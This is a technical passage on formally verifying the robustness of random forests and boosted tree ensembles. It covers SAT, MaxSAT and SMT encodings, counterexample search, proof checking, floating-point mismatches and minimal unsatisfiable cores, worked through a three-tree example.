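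TEA uses a sequential counter instead, which goes through the trees one at a time. The variable S(j, k) is true if at least j of the first k trees vote for the class in question. There are two ways for this to happen. Either the first k − 1 trees already supply j votes, or they supply j − 1 and tree k adds another:

```
S(j, k)  ↔  S(j, k−1)  ∨  (vote of tree k  ∧  S(j−1, k−1))
```

S(0, k) is always true, and S(j, k) is false if j is larger than k. Each class has its own counter. For N trees, a counter has N(N + 1)/2 variables, most of which take four clauses, for a total of 2N² clauses, or 20,000 for a hundred trees.

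With more than two classes, the winner may have less than half of the votes, so TEA adds a plurality rule. Write Sp(j) for "at least j of all the trees vote for class p". For every pair of classes p and q, and for each relevant j:

```
Sq(j) ∧ ¬Sp(j)                            →  ¬win(p)
Sp(j) ∧ (¬Sq(j+1) for every q other than p)  →  win(p)
```

The first line stops p from winning if another class reaches j votes and p does not. The second makes p a winner if p has j votes and no other class has more than j. The winner always has at least an equal share of the votes, so j only needs to range from that share to just over half.

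In a tie, these rules make both classes winners. A single clause encodes the change of class by requiring win(q) for at least one class q other than the original, so every tie for first place that includes the original class counts as a counterexample. An "unsat" result is correct under any tie rule, but some counterexamples will be false alarms if the software breaks the tie in favour of the original class. Gisolfi left ties unbroken in the published rules to keep them short, but broke them in a fixed order in some experiments.

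For a forest of a hundred trees with 64 leaves each and ten classes, the counters make up most of the formula:

| Part of the formula | Growth | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Node rules | linear in the number of nodes | 37,900 |
| Order constraints, if all thresholds differ | linear in the number of nodes | under 6,300 |
| Votes | linear in leaves, plus trees × classes | 7,400 |
| Vote counters | trees² × classes | 200,000 |
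| Plurality rule | trees × classes² | 4,200 |
| Perturbation region | linear in the number of features | at most 2 per feature |

### Rounding the region to the grid

The perturbation region enters the formula as fixed threshold variables. If feature i runs from oi − ε to oi + ε, the encoder compares each threshold t with the two ends:

```
t ≥ oi + ε      "xi ≤ t" is true throughout the region
t < oi − ε      "xi ≤ t" is false throughout the region
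otherwise       "xi ≤ t" stays open
```

It only has to set the nearest threshold on each side, because the order constraints settle those further out.

This enlarges the region to whole cells. In the example with ε = 1.5, the true region has x1 from 2.5 to 5.5 and x2 from 4.5 to 7.5, while the formula covers every x1 and all x2 above 4 and up to 8. The enlargement does not change the result, because each of these cells overlaps the true region and the ensemble is constant inside a cell. To get a concrete counterexample from a solution, TEA intersects the cell with the region and can use any point in the intersection.

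Rounding each feature separately works because the region is a box, and a cell overlaps a box whenever their intervals overlap on every feature. It fails for the L1 norm. If the region is all points within an L1 distance of 2 from (4, 6), rounding would include the cell that contains (3, 4), although that cell is 3 away, and produce a false counterexample.

Thresholds at the ends of the region need care. Gisolfi's region excludes inputs at distance exactly ε, so at ε = 2 TEA sets u4 to false, which excludes x2 = 4. If the region includes its boundary, u4 must stay unset. At the upper end, Gisolfi's published rule sets only the variables for thresholds strictly above oi + ε. At ε = 2 this leaves u8 unset, and the solver could return the cell with x1 > 5 and x2 > 8, which lies entirely outside the region. Setting u8 to true, as in the rule above, prevents this.

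### The example at ε = 1.5 in clauses

Three more variables count the −1 votes. Let g mean that at least one of trees A and B outputs −1, h that both do, and w that at least two of the three trees do. The whole query then has ten variables and 22 clauses:

```
region:    ¬u4             u8
order:     ¬t3 ∨ t5        ¬u4 ∨ u8
tree A:    a ∨ t5          ¬a ∨ ¬t5
tree B:    b ∨ ¬u4         ¬b ∨ u4
tree C:    c ∨ ¬t3         c ∨ u8          ¬c ∨ t3 ∨ ¬u8
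counter:   g ∨ ¬a          g ∨ ¬b          ¬g ∨ a ∨ b
           ¬h ∨ a          ¬h ∨ b          h ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b
           w ∨ ¬h          w ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬g     ¬w ∨ c ∨ h      ¬w ∨ g ∨ h
change:    w
```

SAT solvers read such formulas in DIMACS, a plain text format that represents variables as numbers and negation as a minus sign. If t3 is variable 1 and t5 is variable 2, the first of the order constraints is the line "-1 2 0", where the 0 ends the clause.

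A solver can refute this formula by unit propagation alone. Unit propagation looks for a clause in which every part but one is already false, and makes the remaining part true. The one-part clauses start it off:

| Clause | Consequence |
|---|---|
| ¬u4, u8 and w | u4 is false; u8 and w are true |
| ¬b ∨ u4 | b is false |
| ¬h ∨ b | h is false |
| ¬w ∨ c ∨ h | c is true |
| ¬w ∨ g ∨ h | g is true |
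| ¬g ∨ a ∨ b | a is true |
| ¬a ∨ ¬t5 | t5 is false |
| ¬c ∨ t3 ∨ ¬u8 | t3 is true |
| ¬t3 ∨ t5 | contradiction: t3 is true and t5 is false |

This is the same contradiction as in the SMT query, but it comes from an order constraint instead of arithmetic.

At ε = 2, with the boundary included, the clause ¬u4 disappears. Unit propagation then stops early and the solver has to guess. If it sets u4 and t3 to true, b and c become true, a becomes false and every clause holds. This solution corresponds to the cell with x1 ≤ 3 and x2 ≤ 4. The part of the cell inside the region has x1 from 2 to 3 and x2 = 4, which includes the known counterexample (3, 4).

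### A shorter way to compare votes

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) published a CNF encoding of voting forests in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, a few months before Gisolfi's thesis appeared. They wanted to find which features suffice for a prediction, but their formula also describes the forest and a change of class. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) present the encoding again in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, alongside encodings for other ensembles.

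Their encoding does not work out a winner. It compares the predicted class p directly with a rival q. In a forest of n trees, q has more votes than p exactly when:

```
(trees that vote for q) + (trees that do not vote for p)  ≥  n + 1
```

The second term is n minus the votes for p, so this is the ordinary comparison rearranged. Because both terms now count true statements, one counter over 2n statements replaces two counters and a comparison. Izza and Marques-Silva give a tie to the class that comes first in a fixed order, so a rival that precedes p needs a total of only n to win.

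Writing this out for every rival takes one counting constraint for each class other than p. Izza and Marques-Silva use only two, however many classes there are. One covers the rivals before p in the order, and the other covers those after it. Selector variables let the solver choose a rival, and n further variables copy that rival's votes into the constraint. The other constraint receives a dummy rival with all n votes, so it has no effect.

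Izza and colleagues count the votes with cardinality networks, circuits that sort true/false values and grow more slowly than the square of the number of trees. They report 59,922 clauses for a hundred-tree forest that recognizes the ten handwritten digits, less than a third of the number that ten of TEA's counters would need.

With two classes, a single bound on the rival's votes is enough. The rival needs more than half of the votes if it comes second in the order, but only half if it comes first. For a rival that comes first, the bound has to be n/2 rounded up. Izza and colleagues round it down, which works for their hundred-tree forests but not for an odd number of trees, since one vote out of three would then win.

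### Boosted trees and MaxSAT

Counting votes does not work for boosted trees, because their leaves hold real numbers. Let r1, r2 and so on be 1 if the input reaches the corresponding leaf and 0 otherwise. The total for a class is a weighted sum such as 0.43·r1 − 0.22·r2 + …, and comparing two totals gives a pseudo-Boolean constraint, a linear inequality over true/false variables. A hundred trees can cast only 0 to 100 votes for a class, so a counter can have a variable for each possible number, but a weighted sum can have a different value for every combination of leaves, which is far too many for a counter.

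There are other ways to translate pseudo-Boolean constraints into clauses, such as using circuits that add binary numbers, but Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues warn in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* that these can be computationally demanding. Their method avoids the translation by using MaxSAT, a version of SAT with hard clauses and weighted soft clauses. The solver looks for an assignment that satisfies every hard clause and maximizes the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses.

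The hard clauses contain the order constraints and the trees, with exactly one leaf per tree. The leaf values become the weights of the soft clauses, chosen so that the solver maximizes this difference:

```
(total of rival class q) − (total of predicted class p)
```

If the maximum is negative, q cannot win on any input the hard clauses allow. If it is zero, q can at best tie, and if it is positive, the solution is a counterexample. Each rival needs its own optimization. A negative leaf value would give a negative weight, so the encoder instead assigns a positive weight to avoiding that leaf and subtracts a constant from the result.

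Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a small XGBoost model that has two trees for each of three species of iris. For a flower with sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2, the totals are 0.723 for setosa, −0.404 for versicolor and −0.416 for virginica. They fix some features and free the others, but a perturbation region works just as well. With ε = 1, the petal length stays below 2.45, the only threshold in the setosa trees, so setosa's total stays at 0.723. Versicolor's total can rise to 0.641 if the sepal width falls below 2.95, and virginica's cannot rise at all. The maximum differences from setosa's total are therefore −0.082 for versicolor and −1.139 for virginica. Both are negative, so the prediction is robust. At ε = 1.05, the petal length can reach 2.45, which lowers setosa's total to −0.415 and changes the prediction to versicolor.

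The solver rarely has to find the exact maximum, since only its sign matters. It can stop as soon as it finds a solution with a positive difference or proves that none exists.

Ignatiev and colleagues compared MaxSAT with an SMT encoding solved by Z3 on boosted models for 21 datasets, with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3 or 4. The task was to find a set of features that fixes the prediction and from which no feature can be removed, which takes a series of checks. MaxSAT averaged 3.2 seconds per prediction, with a longest run of 42 seconds, while SMT averaged 16.7 seconds, with a longest run of almost 25 minutes. MaxSAT was faster even though its formulas were much larger. On a dataset with 11 classes, it had 82,625 clauses against 4,576 SMT constraints, but took 25 seconds on average compared with 151 for SMT.

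Izza and colleagues extended the MaxSAT encoding to forests that average probabilities, first in a 2025 report and then in their 2026 paper. They replace each tree with one copy per class, and each copy's leaves hold the probabilities of that class. An averaging forest then has the same form as a boosted model, and so does a voting forest if the leaves hold 1 or 0. MaxSAT was again faster than SMT on most datasets, although SMT was as fast or faster on some small two-class problems.

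They also added a robustness check, but it works only for voting forests and limits only the number of changed features (L0), not the size of each change (L∞). All but a given number of features must stay in their original intervals, and the rest can take any value. On 31 datasets, with forests of 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, the average time per check ranged from 0.05 to 2.7 seconds.

Izza and colleagues recommend their encodings for trees up to depth 6 and expect them to become unusable at a depth of about 8 to 10, because the formula grows exponentially with depth. TEA's CNF encoding handled forests with a maximum depth of 20, so this limit does not apply to CNF in general. A full tree of depth 20 would have about a million leaves, but a trained tree cannot have more leaves than training examples. TEA's formula grows with the number of nodes actually in the trees, and its node variables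 avoid writing out each path in full.

### Choosing between SMT and CNF

Whether to use CNF depends largely on the type of forest. CNF suits forests that vote and averaging forests whose leaves all have probabilities of 1 or 0. Scikit-learn's forests average by default, and Izza and colleagues had to modify the library to obtain forests that vote. Replacing an averaging forest with a voting one just to use a SAT solver would mean verifying a different model.

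For boosted trees and other averaging forests, SMT is the most direct option because it represents the leaf values exactly. MaxSAT can be faster, but the solver must accept weights that are not whole numbers, and Ignatiev and colleagues knew of only two that did. Rounding the leaf values to multiples of some unit u would make more solvers usable, but each tree could then be off by up to u/2. With a hundred trees, a total could be off by up to 50u, and a proof would have to allow for that much error. Voting forests need no such margin, because the only numbers in TEA are the thresholds and the ends of the region, and the encoder compares them before the solver starts.

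The evidence on speed is less direct, because the comparisons between MaxSAT and SMT timed the computation of explanations, not robustness checks at a given ε. Gisolfi's main comparison for local robustness was with VoTE, the successor to Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's VoRF. VoTE enumerates boxes and uses no SMT solver, and neither tool was consistently faster. A SAT solver should probably do well on a voting forest, since it has no arithmetic to handle, but these experiments do not show how much this helps.

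CNF has a clearer advantage when someone else has to check the result. Many SAT solvers can write an "unsat" proof in a standard format that a small separate program can check, and TEA retrieves such proofs from CaDiCaL. Proof formats for SMT differ more from solver to solver. In either case, the proof shows only that the formula is unsatisfiable, not that it encodes the problem correctly. If an encoder wrote t5 → t3 instead of t3 → t5, it would remove every input with x1 between 3 and 5, including the original one, and a proof checker would not detect the error.

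## Running the solver and checking its answer against the deployed model

A solver returns "sat", "unsat" or, if it stops without an answer, "unknown". The result applies to the formula, which can differ in small ways from the deployed model, the program that actually makes the predictions.

### From one counterexample to all of them

At ε = 2, the solver might return (3, 4) for the three-tree example. Running this point through the trees shows which leaf it reaches in each. The boxes of those leaves intersect in the box x1 ≤ 3 and x2 ≤ 4, and every input in it changes the prediction. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) describes VoTE, which also returns a box and its output as a counterexample.

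The next step is to run the counterexample through the deployed model. Z3 computes with exact fractions and may return a value like 10/3, which has no exact floating-point form. Rounding can push such a value across a threshold, so testing a point from the middle of the box also helps. If the middle point changes the class but the solver's point doesn't, the cause is probably rounding or a wrong comparison at a threshold. If neither point changes the class, the error is likely larger.

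To find more counterexamples, the encoder adds a constraint that excludes the known ones. Excluding only the point (3, 4) would be useless, since the solver could return (2.9, 4) next. Excluding the whole box takes one line:

```
x1 > 3  ∨  x2 > 4
```

The solver might now return (5.5, 4), whose box is x1 > 5 and x2 ≤ 4. Excluding that box too makes the formula unsatisfiable, which proves that the list is complete. In CNF, a single clause excludes a box by requiring the input to miss at least one of the leaves just found.

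Gisolfi used this method to study fairness in a forest of ten trees trained on census data. The solver searched for pairs of people who differ only in race and sex but whose vote counts for the class "earns more than $50,000" are at least six apart. It found 1,386 counterexamples in which a white man got more votes than an otherwise identical white woman, and 25 in which the woman got more. Each counterexample is a box, though, which may be tiny or describe nobody who exists.

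### Filtering out ranges of violating inputs

Listing every box soon becomes impractical, because many neighbouring leaf combinations may violate the same property. *Formal Verification of a Decision-Tree Ensemble Model* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2020) therefore groups violating inputs into larger boxes. A filter in front of the model then rejects any input inside these boxes or passes it to other software. Retraining on the counterexamples is an alternative, but it can create new violations elsewhere.

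The method builds the boxes as follows:

1. Z3 finds one violating input, and a new box starts with just that point.
2. For each feature, Z3 checks a strip along the box's upper side and another along its lower side. If a strip contains a violation, the box grows to include it.
3. This repeats until no neighbouring strip contains a violation.
4. A new constraint excludes the box, and the search starts again. It ends when Z3 returns "unsat".

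In the example at ε = 2, with strips of width 1, a box that starts at (3, 4) grows left to x1 = 2. It does not grow right, because the strip from 3 to 4 contains no violation. A second search from (5.5, 4) produces a box from 4.5 to 6, although inputs between 4.5 and 5 keep their class. With strips of width 3, the first box would cover everything from 2 to 6. Wider strips need fewer solver calls but block more harmless inputs.

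To trim a large box, the method cuts it along the sides of violation-free strips found earlier, uses Z3 to check each piece for violations, and drops the pieces that have none. The order of the cuts affects how much it can drop, so it tries several random orders and keeps the one that leaves the smallest volume.

Sato and colleagues tried this on an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth 3, which predicts house prices from seven features:

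| Rule | Result | Solver calls | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living area of 7,000 square feet or more means a price of at least $500,000 | One box, trimmed to 74% of its volume | 822 | 18 minutes |
| The price is above $50,000 | Two boxes | 1,097 | 12 minutes |
| The price is below $10 million | Proved | 1 | 1.5 seconds |

Even after trimming, some of the boxes for the first rule start at 6,977 square feet, where the rule doesn't apply.

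For rules like these, checking the model's output would be simpler. A price check needs no solver and blocks only real violations. Sato and colleagues prefer the input filter because it acts before the model runs, but this helps only if the model's running time matters. However, an output check can't test robustness, because one prediction doesn't show whether nearby inputs get another class.

The filter's guarantee depends on the final "unsat", because if the search stops early, there may be violations outside the boxes found so far. Sato and colleagues suggest using such partial results as extra training data. *Formal Verification and Summarization of Results for Tree Ensemble Models* (Matsunaga and Yoshimura, 2024) enumerates all violations and then summarizes them as regions. On four datasets, this was faster than existing methods and gave better summaries.

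### What a proof adds to "unsat"

SAT solvers are large, heavily optimized programs, and a bug could make one return "unsat" for a satisfiable formula. A machine-checkable proof removes the need to trust the solver. It is a list of new clauses, each of which follows from the clauses before it, ending with the empty clause, which can never be true. Take this formula:

```
p ∨ q        p ∨ ¬q        ¬p ∨ q        ¬p ∨ ¬q
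```

Unit propagation can't start here, because no clause has only one part. A proof needs two lines, "p" and the empty clause. To check "p", the checker assumes that p is false. The first clause then makes q true and the second makes it false, so p has to be true. With p added, the last two clauses also make q both true and false, which gives the empty clause.

A hard query may need a proof with millions of lines, but the checker can be a short program because it repeats this simple step for each line. Urban and Miné describe a similar advantage of proof assistants, which check every proof with a small trusted core.

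The encoder needs its own tests. One is to fix the input to the original and drop the requirement that the class change. The formula should then be satisfiable and give the model's prediction. This test would catch the reversed order constraint t5 → t3, which excludes the original input. It can be repeated on as many other inputs as time allows.

### Timeouts are not proofs

"Unknown" usually means that the solver hit a time or memory limit. The input may be robust, or it may have a counterexample that the solver had not yet found. Counting a timeout as "robust" would therefore make the verifier unsound. This is an easy mistake to make in code, for example by calling an input robust whenever the result is not "sat".

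Suppose a solver proves 60 of 100 inputs robust, finds counterexamples for 25 and times out on 15. The share of robust inputs is then between 60% and 75%. Leaving out the timeouts would give 71%, but this assumes that the timed-out inputs are robust at the same rate as the others. That assumption may well be wrong, for instance if inputs whose r* is close to ε take longest to settle.

### Finding r* by binary search

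Binary search can find r* because an input that is robust for one ε is also robust for every smaller ε, since the smaller region lies inside the larger one. Each query tests the midpoint between a lower and an upper bound on r*, and the midpoint then replaces one of those bounds.

For the input (4, 6), the search can start with bounds of 0 and 5, since the region at ε = 5 contains the counterexample (3, 4):

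| ε tested | Result | New bounds on r* |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | sat | 0 to 2.5 |
| 1.25 | unsat | 1.25 to 2.5 |
| 1.875 | unsat | 1.875 to 2.5 |
| 2.1875 | sat | 1.875 to 2.1875 |
| 2.03125 | sat | 1.875 to 2.03125 |
| 1.953125 | unsat | 1.953125 to 2.03125 |

Each query halves the gap between the bounds, which converge to 2. Gisolfi stops such a search at a chosen precision. When features have different scales, he starts with a separate bound for each one, such as its standard deviation, and searches for the largest factor by which all the bounds can grow.

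Using the box around each counterexample speeds this up. At ε = 2.5 there are three possible boxes:

```
x1 ≤ 3  and  x2 ≤ 4
x1 > 5  and  x2 ≤ 4
x1 > 5  and  x2 > 8
```

All three are at distance 2 from (4, 6), so the first "sat" result lowers the upper bound to 2, whichever box the solver finds. One more query at 1.5 rules out the only other threshold distance, 1. A hundred trees with 63 tests each have at most 6,300 threshold distances, so the search takes about 13 queries. Because the queries test values between neighbouring distances, it doesn't matter whether the region includes its boundary.

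A timeout changes neither bound. If the query at 1.875 had timed out, the bounds on r* would still be 1.25 and 2.5, and the search could try another value between them. Treating the timeout as "unsat" could raise the lower bound above r*.

In *Actionable Model-Centric Explanations*, Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues instead start with a small region and widen it until a counterexample appears. They used this method to find what would change a forest's prediction for 17 misclassified cases in a breast cancer dataset. Widening the region avoids queries about very large regions, but it can take many more queries than a binary search if the steps are small.

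### Where the formula and the model disagree

Most documented mismatches arose when people moved a model from one program to another. Moving a model requires rebuilding its predictions from the trees, as verification does, so the same mistakes can occur in both.

| Mismatch | Typical symptom |
|---|---|
| The formula counts votes, but the library averages probabilities | Different classes at ordinary test inputs, mostly where the trees are closely divided |
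| The tie rules differ | Counterexamples with equal totals that the model does not confirm |
| The formula uses ≤ and the model uses <, or the reverse | Differences only at inputs exactly on a threshold |
| The model rounds inputs or thresholds and the formula does not | Differences very close to a threshold, where the total jumps by the gap between two leaves |
| The model rounds its sums and the formula does not | Totals that differ in the last digits, and different classes only at near-ties |
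| The formula leaves out a constant such as XGBoost's base score | Every total is off by the same amount |
| The formula leaves out preprocessing | Wrong classes even at the original inputs, or nearly every input appears robust |

Scikit-learn's forests average their trees' class probabilities, according to the library's *RandomForestClassifier* page and *Ensemble methods* guide. Gisolfi trained the census forests in scikit-learn with a maximum depth of 5, but encoded each leaf as a vote for its most common class. Leaves at that depth often contain a mix of classes, so the results hold for a forest that votes but may not hold for scikit-learn's predict function.

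The *RandomForestClassifier* page gives no rule for ties, but the code picks the first of the tied classes. There seems to be no published case of a tie causing a wrong robustness result. Rounding makes ties harder to model, because totals that are equal in exact arithmetic may differ when a computer adds them. For example, in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1.

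Scikit-learn tests whether a feature is ≤ the threshold, whereas XGBoost uses <. Microsoft's Hummingbird, which converts tree ensembles into code for neural-network libraries, needed a correction for such differences. *Fix several numerical precision issues in tree-based models* added a setting for the comparison, with ≤ as the default. Random tests rarely land exactly on a threshold, but solvers often return boundary values, so a wrong comparison in the encoding is likely to show up as a false counterexample, though it can also hide a real one without any such warning.

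Scikit-learn converts inputs to 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, but compares them with 64-bit thresholds. An input of 0.1 becomes roughly 0.1000000015, so it fails the test x ≤ 0.1 that it would pass in exact arithmetic. *Float, double with ONNX* (2019) describes how this mismatch caused wrong predictions in models converted to ONNX, a format for running models outside the library that trained them. It corrects the predictions by adjusting the thresholds.

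An encoder can round each threshold down to a 32-bit number and round the ends of the perturbation region the way the library rounds inputs. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so every perturbed input, once rounded, still falls inside the rounded region.

Rounding errors are bigger for large numbers. The date 20180131, stored as a number, becomes 20180132 in 32 bits, so XGBoost treats the two values as equal. *Float precision at split boundaries* lists XGBoost among the models most prone to such errors because it stores everything in 32 bits. LightGBM, another boosting library, uses 64-bit thresholds. When its predictions change after conversion to ONNX, *Lightgbm, double, discrepencies* attributes the change to ONNX's 32-bit thresholds. If the converted model is in use, verification should be done on that model.

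ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* explains that switching to 32 bits usually does little harm when a model's output is continuous. A tree's output is discontinuous, so even a tiny rounding error can send an input to a different leaf.

**Rounded sums.** The result of a floating-point sum depends on its precision and order. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on verifying neural networks, gives the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built VoTE to use 32-bit numbers and add up the trees' outputs before dividing, so that it would make the same rounding errors as the libraries it supports. A verifier can't always copy the order, because when scikit-learn runs its trees in parallel, the order in which it adds their results may vary.

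A safety margin avoids this problem. The rounding error of a 32-bit sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1) × 2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. For a hundred leaf values between −1 and 1, that is about 0.0006 per total. If the formula uses the condition sq > sa − 0.0012 instead of sq > sa, an "unsat" result holds for any order of addition.

A neural network verifier that ignores rounding can produce false proofs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of a complete verifier. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a network with manipulated weights that still classified 98.33% of handwritten digits correctly. A verifier certified some of its predictions as robust, but in 32-bit arithmetic the class changed within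 the certified distance. No comparable attack on a tree ensemble verifier seems to have been published.

**Missing constants.** In the XGBoost forum thread *How to make predictions using the model text dump*, a user added a base score of 0.5 to the leaf values, as advised, but the result matched the library's only without it. This is probably because XGBoost treats the base score of a two-class model as a probability, and a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a total of 0. Base scores can also make rounding errors worse. Capital One's *Pitfalls of Incorrectly Tuned XGBoost Hyperparameters* compares one saved model under two versions of XGBoost and warns that predictions become numerically unstable when the base score is much larger than the target values.

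**Preprocessing.** Many models rescale each feature before the trees use it, for example by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the formula compares unscaled incomes in dollars with thresholds on the scaled values, almost every income is above every threshold. Small changes in income then don't affect any test, so the model looks far more robust than it is. There seems to be no documented case of this in robustness verification, but even a small difference in scaling can matter. ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* describes a conversion that replaces x / y with x × (1 / y). These expressions can round differently, which may send an input down another path in a tree.

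Scikit-learn's forests also accept missing values and send them to a child node chosen during training. A real-valued variable in a formula always has a value, so a proof covers only inputs with no missing values. The formula can cover missing values if it has an extra true/false variable for each feature that may be missing and encodes the branch the model takes when that feature is missing.

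## Minimal unsatisfiable cores: why the class of an input cannot change

An "unsat" result proves that an input is robust but doesn't show why. For the input (4, 6) at ε = 1.5, no value of x1 can change the class while x2 stays between 4.5 and 7.5, so the proof doesn't need the limits on x1. A solver can return this kind of reason as an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that is contradictory on its own.

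Nie, Shi and Huang use minimal cores in their SMT-based tool *VARF* to explain why a random forest is robust at a given input. They also propose a score, Local Robustness Feature Importance, to identify the features that matter most for that robustness. They tested the tool on two public datasets and say it can verify large models.

### What makes a core minimal

A set of constraints is a minimal unsatisfiable core (MUC) if its members cannot all hold, but removing any one of them makes the rest satisfiable. In *MUC-driven Feature Importance Measurement and Adversarial Analysis for Random Forest*, Ma, Shi and colleagues take over VARF's definition and illustrate it with four constraints:

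```
x > 1
y < 0
y > x
y > −3
```

The top three constraints cannot all hold together, but any two of them can, so they form a minimal unsatisfiable core (MUC). The constraint y > −3 is not needed for the contradiction.

A minimal core is not always the smallest one. If we add x < 0 to the list, then x > 1 and x < 0 form another MUC, with only two members. The three-member core is still minimal, because removing any one member leaves two that can be satisfied together.

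Ma and colleagues say the core comes from a formula in CNF, but they use "CNF" more loosely than is usual in SAT solving. The parts of their formula are whole subformulas, such as everything that describes one tree, and a core is a set of these parts.

The explanation is harder to find in a core of actual CNF clauses. In the 22-clause version of the example at ε = 1.5, unit propagation used 11 clauses to reach the contradiction, and those 11 form a MUC. Nine of them describe the trees, the threshold order, the vote counter and the change of class. Only ¬u4 and u8 come from the perturbation region, and both are about x2.

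### Asking the solver for a core

To get an explanation in terms of features, the encoder names each feature's part of the region and leaves everything else unnamed. The solver then picks the core from the named constraints and treats the others as fixed background. In the example's SMT-LIB query, an option at the start turns cores on, the two lines for the region get names, and a command at the end asks for the core. For ε = 0.5, these lines are:

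```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(assert (! (and (<= 3.5 x1) (<= x1 4.5)) :named r1))
(assert (! (and (<= 5.5 x2) (<= x2 6.5)) :named r2))
(get-unsat-core)
```

The exclamation mark attaches a name to a constraint. Z3's Python interface does the same with the method assert_and_track, which ties a constraint to a true/false variable. Bjørner (2025) explains in *Programming Z3* that the cores then consist of these variables.

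In the version with output variables wA, wB and wC, naming the trees as well would add no information, because every tree would be in every core. Dropping tree A's formula, for example, leaves wA free, so the solver can set it to −100 and make the sum negative.

A name can cover several constraints, such as the lower and upper bounds of an interval. Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski call a minimal core of such bundles a group MUC in *Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT* (2016). The 0/1 features of a one-hot category should also share a name. Otherwise the core may contain only two of a category's three columns, because those two determine the third.

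The core a solver returns may not be minimal. For the query above, a solver could correctly return r1, r2 or both. Z3 does not minimize cores by default, according to *Add note about minimized unsat cores to C API docs*, a change to its documentation. The settings sat.core.minimize and smt.core.minimize turn minimization on, which takes extra computation. cvc5 behaves similarly. Its tutorial page *SMT Solver Outputs* explains that solvers try to keep cores small but avoid running additional queries for this. cvc5's developers (2024) provide a separate option, minimal-unsat-cores, for smaller cores.

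How much a default core leaves out depends on the proof the solver finds. In the forum thread *getting a good unsat core with z3 logic qf bv*, a user complains that Z3 always returned every named constraint, while another solver, Yices, often found a smaller core for the same problem. The reply explains that each solver lists the constraints used in its own proof, and the proofs can be very different.

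### Shrinking a core by deletion

Any solver can produce a minimal core if we call it repeatedly:

1. Start with the named constraints in the core that the solver returned.
2. Remove one of them and run the solver on the rest, together with the background.
3. If the result is "unsat", leave the constraint out for good. If it is "sat", put it back.
4. Stop when every constraint has had one turn.

Each constraint needs to be tested only once because adding constraints can never make a contradictory set satisfiable. If the solver returns "sat" when we remove a constraint, any later set without that constraint is a subset of the one we tested, so it must be satisfiable too. Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification* that the number of checks therefore grows linearly with the number of features, even though the number of subsets grows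 exponentially.

If the solver times out and returns "unknown" after a constraint is removed, that constraint has to be put back. The final set is then still a core, but it may not be minimal.

Suppose the solver returns a core with both constraints for the example at ε = 0.5, and we try removing x1's first. With x2 between 5.5 and 6.5, tree B outputs +1, and A and C still can't both output −1, so we leave x1's constraint out. Removing x2's constraint too would allow the counterexample (3, 4), so we put it back, and the minimal core is {x2}.

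If we try removing x2's constraint first, we get a different core. With x1 between 3.5 and 4.5, tree A outputs +1. A flip would then need −1 from both B and C, which is impossible because it requires x2 ≤ 4 and x2 > 8. So x2's constraint stays out and the core is {x1}. Both cores are correct, and which one we get depends on the order of removal.

At ε = 1.5, the only MUC is {x2}, so as long as x2 stays within its limits, x1 can take any value without changing the class. {x1} is no longer a core because the limits on x1 now allow x1 = 2.5, and the class changes at (2.5, 4). It stops being a core at ε = 1, where x1 can first reach 3.

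### Every core blocks every flip

The three-tree ensemble predicts the other class in three boxes. If we treat the lower and upper limits of each feature as separate constraints, we can list the ones that keep each box out of the region:

| Box with the other class | Limits that exclude it at ε = 0.5 | Limits that exclude it at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 3 and x2 ≤ 4 | x1 ≥ 3.5, x2 ≥ 5.5 | x2 ≥ 4.5 |
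| x1 > 5 and x2 ≤ 4 | x1 ≤ 4.5, x2 ≥ 5.5 | x2 ≥ 4.5 |
| x1 > 5 and x2 > 8 | x1 ≤ 4.5, x2 ≤ 6.5 | x2 ≤ 7.5 |

A core must contain at least one limit from every row. If it had none from some row, part of that row's box would satisfy the core, so the core would not be contradictory. Conversely, any set with a limit from every row excludes all three boxes and is therefore contradictory. A hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a list. The MUCs are the minimal hitting sets of the rows, meaning that removing any limit would leave some row with none.

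At ε = 0.5 there are three:

```
x1 ≥ 3.5  and  x1 ≤ 4.5
x2 ≥ 5.5  and  x1 ≤ 4.5
x2 ≥ 5.5  and  x2 ≤ 6.5
```

The middle explanation involves both features. As long as x1 stays at or below 4.5 and x2 stays at or above 5.5, x1 can fall and x2 can rise by any amount without changing the class. With only one constraint per feature, a core containing both features would not be minimal, because fixing x1 alone is enough. Finer constraints can therefore give more informative explanations, but they require more solver calls.

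The rows give the sets of constraints that must be removed before a flip becomes possible, called "correction sets". Per feature, both x1 and x2 must be freed at ε = 0.5, while freeing x2 is enough at ε = 1.5. The minimal correction sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal cores, and vice versa. Izza and Marques-Silva trace this duality to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems.

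The duality also gives a way to list all cores. The MARCO algorithm, which Izza and Marques-Silva mention for this purpose, repeatedly picks a set of constraints that its earlier results do not cover. If the set is contradictory, MARCO shrinks it to a core. If not, it adds constraints while the set stays satisfiable, and the constraints left out form a correction set. This works well when there are few cores, but there can be far too many to list.

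### Cores at the unperturbed input

Ma and colleagues do not use a region for their explanations of single predictions. They fix every feature at its original value and ask for a different class:

```
(all the trees)  ∧  x1 = o1  ∧  x2 = o2  ∧  …  ∧  class ≠ a
```

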